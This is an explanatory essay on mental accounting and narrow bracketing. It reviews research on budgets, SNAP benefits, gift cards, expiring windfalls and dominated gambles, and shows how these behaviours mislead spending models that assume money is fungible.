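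Fei, Bartels and Zhang (2024), in *Consumers’ Mental Representation of Expenditures*, get around this problem by changing the cost of a purchase but not what the person receives. In one experiment, 376 Americans imagined that something they had bought last week had cost much more or much less than they thought. They then rated how much they would adjust their spending on three other items. Those who imagined overspending wanted to cut back most on items that people tend to group with the original purchase. This held after Fei and colleagues controlled for how well the items substitute for or complement one another. A person who treated all her money as one budget would cut whatever she would miss least, whether or not it was similar to the original purchase.

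These were stated intentions, but in another of their experiments three of the 302 participants, drawn at random, received $15 to buy what they chose. Participants imagined buying coffee or toilet paper and chose a second item to get free. About 55% chose the item most closely related to the purchase, but more chose the least related item (29%) than the one in between (17%), so relatedness does not predict the whole ranking. Evidence for Heath and Soll's point about typical purchases was weaker still. A further experiment found a similar effect, but it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .09).

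### How closely people keep to their budgets

The formula q = b/p assumes that the household spends exactly b, but people often overspend their budgets. Lukas and Howard (2021), in *The Influence of Budgets on Consumer Spending*, compared budgets with actual spending for users of Money Dashboard, a British app that combines a person's bank accounts and cards. After adjusting for price changes, they found that users exceeded their budgets by 34% for eating and drinking out and by 24% for groceries, but spent almost exactly what they had budgeted for fuel.

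Fuel prices fell by 15.6% over the period, and users spent 15.9% less on fuel than they had budgeted. This near-perfect match is evidence against a fixed budget. With a fixed budget, users would have spent the planned sum and bought more fuel. Instead, they seem to have bought about as much fuel as they had planned and spent less. The comparison is rough because people set their budgets at different times while prices were falling, but it suggests that some budgets are forecasts of what a planned quantity will cost.

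Budgets can influence spending even when people exceed them. Each extra £1 a user budgeted for a category went with 28p more spending on eating and drinking out, 57p more on groceries and 30p more on fuel. If everyone spent exactly their budget, the figure would be £1. These numbers may exaggerate the influence of budgets, since people who love restaurants probably set higher restaurant budgets and would spend more on restaurants even without a budget.

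Users also spent 15% less on eating and drinking out in the month after setting a budget than in the month before. Some of that drop might have happened without a budget, if people tend to set one after an unusually expensive month. Lukas and Howard found a smaller change among similar users who set no budget, but they did not match the two groups on earlier spending. The journal version, Lukas and Howard (2023), adds a field experiment with members of a Canadian credit union. It concludes that people generally keep to their budgets poorly because they set "wildly optimistic" ones, but that budgets still help them spend less, even six months later.

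People seem to treat their budgets more as ceilings than as targets. Zhang, Sussman and colleagues (2022), in *How consumers budget*, surveyed 3,826 American adults. More than 85% said they would change their spending or their limit if they overspent in a category, but fewer than 30% said they would do either if they underspent. A ceiling of b makes demand at price p look like b/p only while the household would otherwise spend more than b. A household that raises its limit after overspending no longer has a fixed budget.

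### What a loose budget does to the estimate

A household that exceeds its category budget can still look like a Cobb-Douglas consumer with no budget. Suppose the invented household exceeds its $200 restaurant budget by 34% every month. It spends $268 whatever a meal costs, so it buys 268/p meals, and the analyst infers a weight of 0.268. This is much closer to the true 0.3 than the estimate when the household keeps to its budget.

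Now suppose that the household always spends halfway between its budget and what it would spend without one. At an income of $1,000 it spends $250, and the analyst infers a weight of 0.25. If its income rises to $1,200, it would spend $360 without a budget and actually spends $280, while the fitted model predicts $300. The prediction is $20 too high, compared with $40 when the household kept strictly to its budget. A looser budget distorts the estimate less, but it is also harder to detect.

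Real overruns are less regular than this. Sussman and Alter (2012), in *The Exception Is the Rule*, found that people budget fairly well for ordinary purchases but underestimate how much they will spend on unusual ones, such as celebrations. The household might spend $200 in most months and $400 in the month of a wedding anniversary. An analyst would get a restaurant weight of about 0.22 by averaging the year and 0.2 by using a typical month, but neither number measures the household's taste for restaurants.

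The analyst also has to know which purchases a budget covers. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 12% of people with budgets only separated necessities from discretionary spending, while about 23% chose the most detailed option, which had separate categories for things like internet, films and exercise. Suppose a household sets aside $200 for going out, and usually spends $150 of it on restaurants and $50 on concerts. One month it buys a $90 concert ticket and spends only $110 on restaurants. The total is still $200, but an analyst who looks only at restaurants will see spending fall with no change in price or income, and may conclude that the household now likes eating out less.

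## Labels on money: benefits, gift cards, windfalls and payment cards

Category budgets are hard to study because an analyst has to guess them from the spending they are supposed to explain, but the source of money is often on record. A benefit arrives on a known date, a gift card carries the name of its shop, and bank records show which card a customer used. If money is fungible, none of this should affect what people buy, and researchers have checked whether it does.

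### When a voucher should act like cash

Suppose the household with $1,000 a month has no restaurant budget and likes to spend 20% of its money on restaurants. It spends $200 there and $800 on everything else. Then an employer gives it a $100 voucher that works only at restaurants. The household was already going to spend more than $100 on restaurants, so it can use the voucher for the first $100 of meals and spend the cash it saves on whatever it likes.

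Economists call a voucher *inframarginal* if it is worth less than the household would spend on the category after receiving the same amount in cash. Let y be the household's cash, b the voucher and f its restaurant spending. The amount left for everything else is

y − max(0, f − b).

When f is greater than b, this equals y + b − f, the amount the household would have left if it had received b in cash. The voucher only rules out spending less than $100 on restaurants, which the household doesn't want to do. Its best choice is therefore the same with the voucher as with cash, as Hastings and Shapiro (2018) show for food benefits in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*. The inframarginal test checks whether people actually behave this way.

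| | Restaurants | Everything else | Restaurant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voucher | $200 | $800 | 20% |
| $100 voucher, treated as cash | $220 | $880 | 20% |
| $100 voucher, fully earmarked for extra meals | $300 | $800 | 27% |

If the household earmarks the voucher, a model that attributes that month's spending to taste will infer a restaurant share of 27%. It will predict $273 of restaurant spending for the next ordinary month, when the household will spend $200. A model that compares the two months can be even further off. Because restaurant spending rose by $100 when the household had $100 more, the model may predict that all of a $100 cash bonus would go to restaurants, when only $20 would.

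The error changes if the model's data omit the voucher. A bank's records cover only the household's own $1,000. If the household treats the voucher as cash, as standard theory expects, it pays for $120 of its $220 of meals from its account and spends $880 on other things, so the bank's model infers a restaurant share of 12% instead of the true 20%. If the household earmarks the voucher, the records show the usual $200 on meals and $800 on other things, and the model correctly infers 20%.

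The test works only for small vouchers. With a $300 voucher, the household would want to spend $260 on restaurants (20% of $1,300), but it would spend the full $300 because the last $40 is worthless anywhere else. This restriction would raise restaurant spending even if the household treated all its money as interchangeable.

### Food benefits in American supermarkets

The most detailed evidence comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which puts money for groceries on an electronic card each month. About a fifth of American households received SNAP benefits in an average month of 2014.

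Hastings and Shapiro obtained loyalty-card records of purchases by nearly half a million regular customers of one grocery chain between 2006 and 2012. The records include how customers paid, which shows when a household began to use SNAP. Hastings and Shapiro concentrated on 24,456 households that went at least six months without using benefits and then used them for at least six months in a row. Among households that ever used SNAP, 94% normally spent more on eligible groceries than they received in benefits, so the benefit should have acted like cash for nearly all of them.

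After joining the food benefit program, the average household received just over $200 a month in benefits and spent about $110 more a month on eligible food, or 50 to 60 cents for each benefit dollar. Its spending on the chain's other products rose by only about $5.

Hastings and Shapiro estimated how the same households spent cash by again treating large swings in petrol prices as changes in income. The estimated effect of an extra dollar of cash on food spending is close to zero, and the margin of error excludes anything above 10 cents. Petrol savings are an imperfect substitute for cash, since the same economists' earlier work suggests that drivers treat petrol money differently from other money. But they also cite other research on low-income Americans that puts the effect at 3 to 17 cents, which is still far below 50 cents.

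People often join SNAP after losing income or having a child, and either could change what they spend on food. Two other comparisons avoid most of this problem. Benefits often stop after a multiple of six months, when households must requalify. In the first month after such a date, average benefits fell by about $12 more than in the following month, and food spending fell by $6 or $7 more. Congress also raised benefits in 2008 and 2009, for reasons unrelated to individual households' circumstances, and recipients spent about 53 cents of each extra dollar on food. Hastings and Shapiro still reject fungibility when they allow the relationship between money and food spending to differ for every household and possibly be nonlinear.

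The data come from one chain, so the households might have moved more of their shopping there when they joined SNAP. That would fully explain the result only if the chain's share of their grocery spending rose by about 15 percentage points. In a national panel, households that shopped mainly at a grocery store raised that store's share by about 1 point while on SNAP.

Earlier research on food benefits found smaller effects or none. Hastings and Shapiro cite Moffitt (1989), who found that replacing food stamps with cash in Puerto Rico did not change food spending, though later reviewers questioned that result. They also cite two papers that analysed the same two randomised trials and reached opposite conclusions about fungibility. Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009) estimated that households spent 16 to 32 cents of each food-stamp dollar on food, against 9 or 10 cents of each cash dollar. Their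 margins of error were 17 to 27 cents, so they could rule out neither equal spending from the two sources nor a substantial label effect. Hastings and Shapiro have far more data, and their margin of error can be as small as 1.5 cents.

Even its estimate is well short of full earmarking. If the invented household put 55 cents of each voucher dollar into extra meals, it would spend $255 on restaurants, and the model would infer a share of 23%.

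Recipients also made less effort to save money on food. They bought fewer store brands and redeemed fewer coupons, but only for products that SNAP covers. An analyst who fitted a choice model to their grocery purchases would conclude that they had become less sensitive to prices, and might attribute this to a taste for name brands. The same model fitted to their purchases of pet food, which SNAP does not cover, would show no such change.

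The kinds of food households bought changed much less. *The Effect of SNAP on the Composition of Purchased Foods* (Hastings, Kessler and Shapiro, 2021) reports that SNAP had a small effect on most measures of the mix and nutritional content of groceries, compared with the differences between households. So a model trained on benefit purchases might describe quite well which foods a household likes but still overestimate how much of a cash bonus the household would spend on food.

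### Cash with a name on it

SNAP has a restriction as well as a label, though the restriction rarely matters. Britain's Winter Fuel Payment has only the label, and the older households who receive it can spend the cash on anything. *Cash by any other name?* (Beatty, Blow and colleagues, 2014) compared households on either side of the eligibility cutoff, allowing for how fuel spending normally changes with a household's total spending. Recipients spent on average £47 of every £100 of the payment on fuel. They would have spent about £3 if they had treated it like other cash. An earlier draft put the figure at £41, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis, but both figures are far above £3.

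The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. If many people retire around the age when the payment begins, they will be at home more in winter and use more fuel regardless of the payment's label. The estimate also describes households near the cutoff, and people in their eighties may respond differently.

The name might discourage other uses too. The Nuffield Foundation's *Changing the name of the Winter Fuel Payment* reports that recipients were up to 62% less likely than similar households to invest in renewable energy technologies. The researchers, at the University of Stirling, attribute this to the name, which seems to encourage people to spend the money on fuel. Age could also explain the difference, since older people have less time to earn back the cost of solar panels, so the finding is convincing only if the two groups were closely matched on age. If the researchers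 are right, an energy company looking at these households' spending may mistake the effect of the name for a lack of interest in solar panels.

Kooreman (2000) also found that families did not treat money as fungible when he studied a child tax credit in the Netherlands. Hastings and Shapiro point out that he compared different families at one time and assumed that spending rises with income in a straight line. That assumption can produce a label effect where none exists. If poor parents spend 30 cents of any extra euro on their children, rich parents spend 10 cents, and the benefit amount varies mostly among the poor, a straight-line model will attribute a larger effect to benefit money than to other income, even if no parent cares where a euro came from. This may not have happened in the Dutch data, but the possibility makes his result weaker evidence than the American one, where Hastings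 and Shapiro could follow the same households as their benefits changed.

An experiment can avoid these problems by assigning the label at random. In *Fungibility, Labels, and Consumption*, Abeler and Marklein (2017) gave guests at a wine restaurant either a voucher for the whole bill or one that covered only part of what they might order. Guests could buy the same meal with either voucher by shifting the rest of their money, so the restriction should not have mattered. Abeler and Marklein call the field evidence only "suggestive" and rely mainly on a laboratory experiment with real money, in which many participants changed what they bought to match a label on part of their budget.

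In a master's thesis, Verhoef (2010) objects that a wine restaurant attracts unusual diners and that the laboratory sample left out economists, who might have been quicker to notice that the label was irrelevant. The second objection has some merit, because participants with stronger mathematical skills responded less to the label. But it concerns how common the behaviour is more than whether it exists, and most of a bank's customers are not economists either.

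### Gift cards

A retailer's gift card can only be spent at that retailer, but it can buy anything there, so the restriction can't explain why someone picks one of the retailer's products over another. In six studies, Reinholtz, Bartels and Parker (*On the Mental Accounting of Restricted-Use Funds*, 2015) found that people shopping with a retailer's own gift card had a stronger preference for products typical of that retailer than people shopping with more flexible money.

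Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #55* gives some of the typicality ratings, on a scale from one to nine. Jeans scored nine and sweaters five for Levi's, while sweaters scored eight and jeans seven for J.Crew. A shopper who likes jeans and sweaters equally should lean towards jeans with a Levi's card and slightly towards sweaters with a J.Crew card. If each shop trained a model on her gift-card purchases, the two models would infer different tastes.

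In real sales data, the giver may have chosen a store's gift card because they knew the recipient needed jeans. A retailer that compares gift-card customers with everyone else will then mix the effect of the card with the effect of the giver's knowledge, a problem that an experiment can avoid.

Gift cards may also encourage treats. *Gift Cards and Mental Accounting*, a paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, describes three studies of this. In one, participants imagined having to buy one enjoyable item and one practical item with a gift card and some cash. They tended to use the gift card for the enjoyable item, but they had to buy both items however they paid. A model fitted only to the gift-card purchases would infer a fondness for treats, when participants had only chosen which money to use for each item.

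### A windfall that expires

For *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) randomly chose 915 customers of a French bank, who each received an unexpected €300 on a prepaid card in May 2022. An MPC, or *marginal propensity to consume*, is the share of extra money that a household spends within some period. The researchers measured it by comparing these households' total card spending and cash withdrawals with those of tens of thousands of households that received nothing.

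None of the three kinds of card allowed cash withdrawals. The plain card lasted five months, after which the bank transferred any unspent money to the customer's account. The expiring card stopped working after three weeks, and the customer lost whatever was left. The shrinking card's balance fell by roughly 10% a week.

| Card | People | Extra household spending after four weeks | Share of the €300 |
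|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 379 | €70 | 23% |
| Expiring | 268 | €183 | 61% |
| Shrinking | 268 | €106 | 35% |

An expiry date is a real rule rather than a label, but the voucher argument still applies, with a time limit replacing the restriction to restaurants. A household could use the card for shopping it had already planned and leave its own money in the bank. Of the households with an expiring card, 88% spent at least €300 from their main account before the deadline on purchases small enough for the card to cover. For them, the deadline should have made no difference to total spending. Many customers did not use up the card first, even when it was losing value. More than a week into the experiment, over 15% of households with an expiring or shrinking card still had enough on it for the day's shopping but paid another way.

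The difference between the plain and expiring cards was 38 percentage points (p = 0.043). After eight and twelve weeks the estimated difference was larger but no longer statistically significant, and the shrinking card did not differ significantly from either of the other cards at any point. So the evidence that the deadline raised spending is decent but not overwhelming. Such an effect also wouldn't require a mental account. Boehm and colleagues suggest that a deadline may raise spending by drawing attention away from other considerations, such as saving.

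They also tested a message much closer to a pure label. Half the recipients got a letter encouraging them to spend the money quickly, on local products and "on items they would not have purchased otherwise". The letter had no significant effect on how much they spent or what they bought. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since a 38-point gap between two cards only just reached significance. Still, people who spent about half of a fuel payment on fuel seem far more suggestible than these recipients. This may be because the words "winter fuel" point to a bill people already pay, while the letter didn't give them a particular category for the money.

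The cards affected what people bought as well as how much. With the plain card, about half of the extra spending went on clothes and other things that last a while. With the expiring card, about half went on services, and with the shrinking card about half went on durables such as furniture and electronics. These splits are rough because the estimated increases in spending were themselves uncertain. But the bank's customers received their cards at random, so the three groups should have had similar tastes on average. A recommender trained on the extra purchases would still have sent each group a different kind of advertisement.

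Even with the plain card, all the extra spending came in the first two or three weeks, whereas someone who spread €300 over the rest of their life would spend only about €6 more a year at 2% interest. A model that used May's purchases to infer a higher standard of living would have been wrong by June.

### New cards and old debts

A payment card can act as a separate account even when it brings no new money. In *Managing Mental Accounts*, Gelman and Roussanov (2024) studied people in Israel who received a store credit card they had not asked for, at effectively random times. Their total spending rose for a while because they used the new card without cutting spending on their old ones. Their debts did not rise correspondingly, and spending rose even among those least short of cash. Gelman and Roussanov interpret this to mean that people treated the new card as an extra budget category and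 left the existing ones unchanged.

This is the opposite of the earlier example, in which a woman moved her groceries to a second card without spending more overall. A bank that sees only the old card would be badly wrong about her but would notice no change in the Israeli case. To the store that issued the new card, a customer would suddenly seem to like its products more. Some of that change might be real if the card came with discounts or reminded people that the store existed, so a rise in total spending does not by itself prove that people treat the card as a separate mental account.

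What people buy on a card may also affect how quickly they pay it off. *The Red, the Black, and the Plastic* (2019) tests Prelec and Loewenstein's theory that paying for a purchase is less painful when people still expect pleasure from it. If so, people should be keener to pay off a hotel stay that is over by the time the bill arrives than a sofa they will use for years. In data from 1.8 million credit-card accounts, cardholders were 10 percentage points more likely to repay debt from non-durable purchases than debt from durable ones.

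Slow repayment is therefore an uncertain sign of financial trouble for a lender. Two customers with the same income and savings may repay at different speeds because one went on holiday and the other furnished a flat. But sofas also tend to cost more than hotel nights, and someone who has just bought a sofa may have little cash left. Before treating the difference as mental accounting, the lender would need to compare debts of similar size among people with similar savings.

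### Short of cash or following the label

The sofa buyer who has run out of cash is an example of a *liquidity effect*, a change in spending caused by gaining or losing the ability to pay now. It can look exactly like a label effect. Suppose a driver has $40 until Friday's payday and needs a $90 tyre. If she gets a $100 gift card for a garage on Tuesday, she will buy the tyre that day. She would have done the same with $100 in cash or a new credit card. In the record, spending on the car immediately follows money for the car, as it would if she had earmarked the gift.

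The driver's problem is that this week's money has a high shadow price, whatever its label. A liquidity effect should therefore be strongest among people with little cash, and any money should produce it. A label effect should remain even when people have plenty of cash, but disappear when the same amount arrives at the same time without the label.

The rise in food spending under SNAP is better explained by the benefit's label as food money than by a shortage of cash. SNAP frees cash that households would otherwise have spent on food, so households short of cash should have bought more of other things too, but spending on the chain's other products hardly rose. Hastings and Shapiro also considered whether impatient households might splurge on food when the benefit arrives. They found that impatience alone could not explain their results, because the benefit was too small to limit what households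 spent on food even at the start of the month. Their model matched the data once they assumed that households find it uncomfortable to depart from a default level of food spending, and that this default rises with the benefit. They estimate that a household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid the discomfort of being $100 away from its default.

In France, even households with savings worth more than two months' income spent a substantial share of the €300. This is evidence that liquidity doesn't explain all of the spending, but it isn't evidence of a label effect. People with savings may spend a windfall quickly because it is small and pleasant to spend. The comparison between cards is more informative because every customer received the same amount at the same time and only the terms differed. However, some customers with the expiring and shrinking cards said in a survey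 that they had brought forward a large purchase, so part of the four-week difference may be a change in timing.

Comparisons between credit cards and cash run into the same difficulty. A shopper with only $20 in her wallet can't spend $60 in cash, whatever she thinks about cards. Buy-now-pay-later schemes, which split a price into instalments, are even harder to interpret. Paying for a $100 coat in four parts helps someone who doesn't have $100 today, but it may also lead someone who does to think of the coat as costing $25. If a shop sells more coats after introducing instalments, it can't separate these two effects using sales figures alone. It would have to look at customers who had enough money in the bank to pay in full, and shops can rarely see their customers' bank balances.

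### What a model needs to know about the money

A model of spending should therefore take the source of the money and the means of payment as inputs. For each payment a person receives, the inputs should include its source, its date, any expiry date and what it can buy. For each purchase, they should include the card, voucher or account used. The time since the money arrived also matters. The French households were back to normal within about three weeks and the Israeli increase was also temporary, but American households were still adjusting their food spending to changes in their benefits more than a year after joining SNAP.

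Many systems have data on only part of a person's finances. A model that uses data from one card at a time, like Visa's, can't distinguish purchases on a new card that replaced others from purchases that added to them. A supermarket knows that a customer paid with SNAP but not what other money she had. A budgeting app that combines several accounts has more complete data, although it may record a gift card only as a purchase by the giver.

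Better inputs will improve forecasts, but they won't necessarily show what the payment method caused, because people choose how to pay. If someone always puts holidays on a credit card, the card will predict holidays very well, but without it they might just book the same holiday by bank transfer. Random or accidental variation in payment method, such as the unrequested cards in Israel, is much better evidence of what would happen if the method changed.

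Developers should also check whether a taste estimated from labelled money holds for cash before they apply it. If a charity used SNAP purchases to predict how a $100 cash grant would affect families' food spending, the benefit data would suggest an increase of $50 to $60. Hastings and Shapiro's evidence on cash suggests less than $10. The charity could therefore overestimate the extra food spending by a factor of five or more, even if it correctly identified which foods the families like.

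The simplest check is to fit the model to months with labelled money and test it on the same people's months without any. For the invented household, a model fitted to the voucher month predicts $273 of restaurant spending in the next month, but the household spent $200. From that gap, a developer can tell that the 27% share depends on the voucher, but not whether the household made a mistake in using it that way. If every month in the data includes a voucher, the developer can't run the check and should use the estimate only to predict what people do with vouchers.

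## Decisions taken one at a time and the period a model observes

So far, the invented household has budgeted by the month, and the analyst's data have been monthly too. Many people budget over some other period. Suppose a man allows himself $50 a week for restaurants, and in four successive weeks he would like to spend $20, $50, $100 and $30. He keeps to his limit, so he spends $20, $50, $50 and $30.

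In week three, the consumer would have gained from a higher limit. An analyst with monthly data sees only that the consumer spent $150 of a $200 allowance. Because $50 was left over, the analyst puts the limit's shadow price at zero. The analyst also underestimates the consumer's taste for restaurants by a quarter, since the consumer wanted $200 worth of meals.

He could have had all of them without exceeding $200 for the month. He left $30 unspent in week one and $20 in week four, which together cover the $50 he went without in week three. He missed this because he bracketed narrowly, deciding each week's spending without considering the other weeks.

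If rₜ is his restaurant spending in week t, he follows four rules, while the analyst checks only one:

- his limits: r₁ ≤ 50, r₂ ≤ 50, r₃ ≤ 50 and r₄ ≤ 50
- the analyst's check: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ ≤ 200

Someone who keeps to the weekly limits will also stay within the monthly limit, usually with money left over, because the total reaches $200 only if they spend the full $50 every week. A budgeting app that recorded $50 unused might suggest cutting the allowance to $150 a month, or $37.50 a week. If they wanted the same things in another month, they would then spend $20, $37.50, $37.50 and $30, a total of $125, and the app would again record unused money, this time $25.

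The period a model observes can also be too short. If the woman with a monthly restaurant budget of $300 spends it all by the 20th, a weekly model would show her taste for restaurants disappearing towards the end of each month and returning on the 1st.

In general, a model's period must match the person's accounting period. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, derive tests for hidden accounts and explicitly assume this match throughout. They note that the assumption would fail for someone who balances a food budget weekly and a clothing budget monthly. Monthly totals would hide that person's weekly food limit, and weekly totals would make an ordinary coat purchase look like overspending. An analyst with dated transactions can at least add them up by week, by month or from one payday to the next, but an analyst with only monthly totals can't recover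 the weekly ones.

### Two gambles on one sheet of paper

Narrow bracketing also distorts estimates of how people feel about risk. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) gave 53 people in London two decisions on the same sheet, with real money at stake. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10, and the second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. They told participants in the instructions that both results would count towards the payment.

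Of these people, 28% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better either way. Economists call the worse combination *dominated*, because nobody who prefers more money to less would pick it over the other. When another 45 people saw the four combinations added up, none picked it. In an American survey with imaginary stakes 100 times as large, 66% chose the dominated combination when they saw two decisions and 6% when they saw the totals.

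Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost any narrow bracketer can choose a dominated combination in this way. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to all its outcomes. Grouping some decisions together doesn't fully prevent such choices. In the model of *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), a person who always avoids dominated combinations can't be bracketing in any way that affects their choices, however coarse the brackets.

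A single-purse model can classify people as risk-seeking when they are risk-averse. In another survey question, people chose between $1,500 for sure and a coin toss paying $1,000 or $2,100, and then between losing $500 for sure and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. In the second choice, 67% took the coin toss. No combination leaves a person worse off than at the start, so a model that considers only totals must classify these people as enjoying risk even when they can only gain. But when a different question showed respondents the totals, 72% chose the option with no risk.

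With small everyday losses, the error can go the other way. Suppose a shopper with $20,000 in savings pays $30 for a warranty on a $200 appliance that has a 10% chance of breaking. Her expected loss without the warranty is only $20. If she thinks about the appliance alone, paying $10 extra for peace of mind isn't strange. But suppose an analyst assumes that she weighed the $200 against all her savings, and uses the standard formula in which risk aversion depends on proportional changes in wealth. To explain the warranty, the formula needs a level of risk aversion at which she would refuse a coin toss that might cost her $170, however much she could win. (She may also just overestimate how often appliances break.)

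Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, describe an experiment by Gneezy and Potters in which people put less money into a risky asset when they decided and saw the returns one period at a time than when they decided three periods ahead. Customers of an investment app that reports returns every day may therefore invest more cautiously than customers of one that reports every quarter, even if both groups have the same tastes.

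### Two shops and one bag of fruit

Dominated gambles show that people don't consider their decisions together, but not what they do instead. Ellis and Freeman's experiments test this directly. In one, 101 students bought imaginary apples and oranges and earned money according to a known formula, 0.4(√apples + √oranges)² dollars. In some rounds they visited two shops, each with its own tokens, and their earnings depended only on the total of each fruit they bought across both shops.

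| How the student decides | Shop 1: 30 tokens, apples 3, oranges 3 | Shop 2: 24 tokens, apples 3, oranges 2 | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop at a time | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Both shops together | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

A student who thinks about both shops buys oranges only where they are cheap, and ends up with more of both fruits. In two similar experiments, students divided money between risky assets or between two strangers. Across all three experiments, Ellis and Freeman (2024) report in *Revealing choice bracketing* that 40–43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, which means considering all the decisions together. Many fitted neither exactly. Ellis and Freeman then assigned people to the model that described them best, with a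 penalty for models flexible enough to fit almost anything, and put 74% in the narrow group, 13% in the broad group and 6% in between.

A model can give each customer a number between 0 and 1 for how broadly she thinks. In the draft's shopping results, the best-fitting number was at or near 0 or 1 for almost everyone, so a model with two types of customer would describe these students better than a model of the average student.

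How people bracket decisions may depend on the task. In their draft, Ellis and Freeman classified 28% of people as broad bracketers in the shopping experiment but only 3% in the experiment with risky assets. They suggest that people may be more likely to combine decisions when the task feels like a problem with a right answer.

Suppose a shopper buys oranges at the more expensive of two stores because she didn't think about her trip to the other one. A supermarket analyst who has her receipts from both stores and assumes she planned the trips together would naturally conclude that she likes the more expensive store's oranges better or hardly cares about price. The analyst would then overestimate her loyalty to that store and underestimate her λ.

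### Money today or money next month

Researchers often measure patience by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. Someone who treated all her money as interchangeable would take whichever payment was worth more at the interest rate available to her, because she could save or borrow to spend the money whenever she liked. Her choices would therefore reveal that interest rate rather than her patience.

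To find out whether people do this, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing*, recruited 128 students with accounts at the same bank and analysed the choices of 118. The students divided up to $21 between two dates four weeks apart, at four-week interest rates from 0% to 28.5%. Some decided when to receive money, and others decided when to pay it. The researchers made every payment by direct bank transfer, which made it as easy as possible for the students to treat the money as part of their savings.

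At 0% interest, a student with a savings account gains by taking all the money at once when receiving it, and by postponing the full amount when paying. Students receiving money took it all at once in 75% of cases, but those paying postponed the full amount in only 14%. Overall, 33% of the students behaved as the single-purse theory predicts, and the share varied from 24% to 46% depending on how the researchers set up the choice.

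Suppose a customer takes $20 today rather than $21 in four weeks. A single-purse model infers that her savings earn, or her debts cost, at least 5% every four weeks, which is about 89% a year. If she was thinking only about the offer, the model greatly overestimates how much she needs cash now. If she also pays off an interest-free instalment early, the model infers from that payment that she values money next month more than money today, so it underestimates what cash is worth to her now.

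Choices about money don't necessarily reveal one fixed level of patience. Students showed no *present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, when they received money in the usual way. The bias seemed largest when they had been given cash in advance and were choosing when to pay it back. Andreoni and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that implied a discount rate, the rate at which something loses value to a person as it moves into the future, of about 5% a year for effort and 87% for money. A model that applied the money rate to everything would make people look far more impatient about work than they are.

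### A week's yoghurt at once

People also choose differently when they buy several things together. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, had students pick snacks for several class meetings. Those who picked them all in advance chose more variety than those who picked one at each meeting. Read and Loewenstein (1995) argue in *Diversification Bias* that people who choose in advance imagine the future occasions as closer together than they will be, and so expect to get tired of a favourite sooner than they will. Simonson puts more weight on people's uncertainty about what they will want later, which would make some variety a sensible precaution.

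Supermarket data mix items bought several at a time with items bought one at a time. Suppose a man buys five yoghurts every Saturday, two strawberry and three of other flavours. At work he buys one yoghurt a day and picks strawberry four days out of five. A model of his Saturday baskets gives strawberry a 40% share, and a model of his canteen purchases gives it 80%. Pooling the data gives 60%, which is wrong for both settings.

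The direction of the error depends on where the developer uses the estimate. A model trained on weekly baskets will overestimate a customer's taste for variety if it recommends one snack at a time, and a model trained on canteen purchases will underestimate the variety he wants in a weekly basket. SHOPPER, the grocery model that fills a basket item by item, can learn that a strawberry yoghurt is less appealing when the basket already has one. But that doesn't show how soon the customer will want another after eating the first, which the developer can only learn by comparing single purchases on different days.

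### Small stakes and a test in Nairobi

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate narrow bracketing. Choosing the dominated gambles cost people only 10p, and the experimenters had already divided the problem into separate decisions. Someone choosing a mortgage has more reason to consider the rest of her finances.

The size of the stakes may explain some narrow bracketing, but it can't explain all of it. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, 34% chose the dominated combination when the small stakes were imaginary, close to the 28% with real money. The share rose to 54% when the imaginary stakes were 100 times as large. But nobody had to pay those sums, and Rabin and Weizsäcker themselves find narrow bracketing less plausible for very large amounts. Bracketing also doesn't explain every mistake, since 29% chose a dominated option in one survey question even when they saw the totals. Experience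 or reflection may help too. Ellis and Freeman found weak signs of learning in the shopping experiment but none in the other two, and Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found that students' retirement choices generally became more consistent after they reconsidered them.

The petrol purchases that Hastings and Shapiro studied are better evidence that people think narrowly about real spending, but they cover one category and don't show how people trade off money over time. The best field evidence on that is in *Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences* (Alem, Loeser and Mahajan, 2024), a ten-week study of 349 people in Nairobi, mostly informal workers. Participants repeatedly chose between 200 shillings now, about two days' income, and other amounts later. They could also put money into a savings account that paid out in week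 ten, at a monthly interest rate of −3%, 0% or 20%. The study gave 150 of them, chosen at random, 8,000 shillings, roughly twelve weeks' income.

If people considered each choice on its own, the gift should have made no difference. But those who received it chose the later payment about 43% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. A model that estimated people's patience before the gift and treated it as fixed would have underestimated how willing they were to wait afterwards.

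They didn't treat their money as interchangeable either. The organisation that ran the choices also offered a savings account through the same phone payment service. At 20% interest, 200 shillings deposited in week six became 240 in week ten. Someone willing to make that deposit should also prefer 260 shillings in week ten to 200 in week six. Yet 48% of those who used the account turned down a later payment with a higher return than the account offered, and 74% of those who accepted a later payment with a lower return than the account never made a deposit.

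The gift changed the choices of richer participants more than those of poorer ones, whose small increase was within the margin of error. Alem and colleagues take this as a sign that poorer people bracket more narrowly, though a small effect in half the sample is weak evidence for that. The NBER version concludes that neither patience nor the return on other investments can explain the choices alone, but that the choices help predict who will save because people differ in patience. A bank could therefore use such questions to predict which customers are likely to open a savings account, but it shouldn't rely on them to work out what interest rate a particular customer would need.

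## Testing spending records for separate accounts

A supermarket or a budgeting app usually has only a record of ordinary purchases, with no experiment like those in France and Nairobi. An analyst can still check whether the purchases are consistent with one person spending from a single budget and, if not, whether they are consistent with spending from separate accounts.

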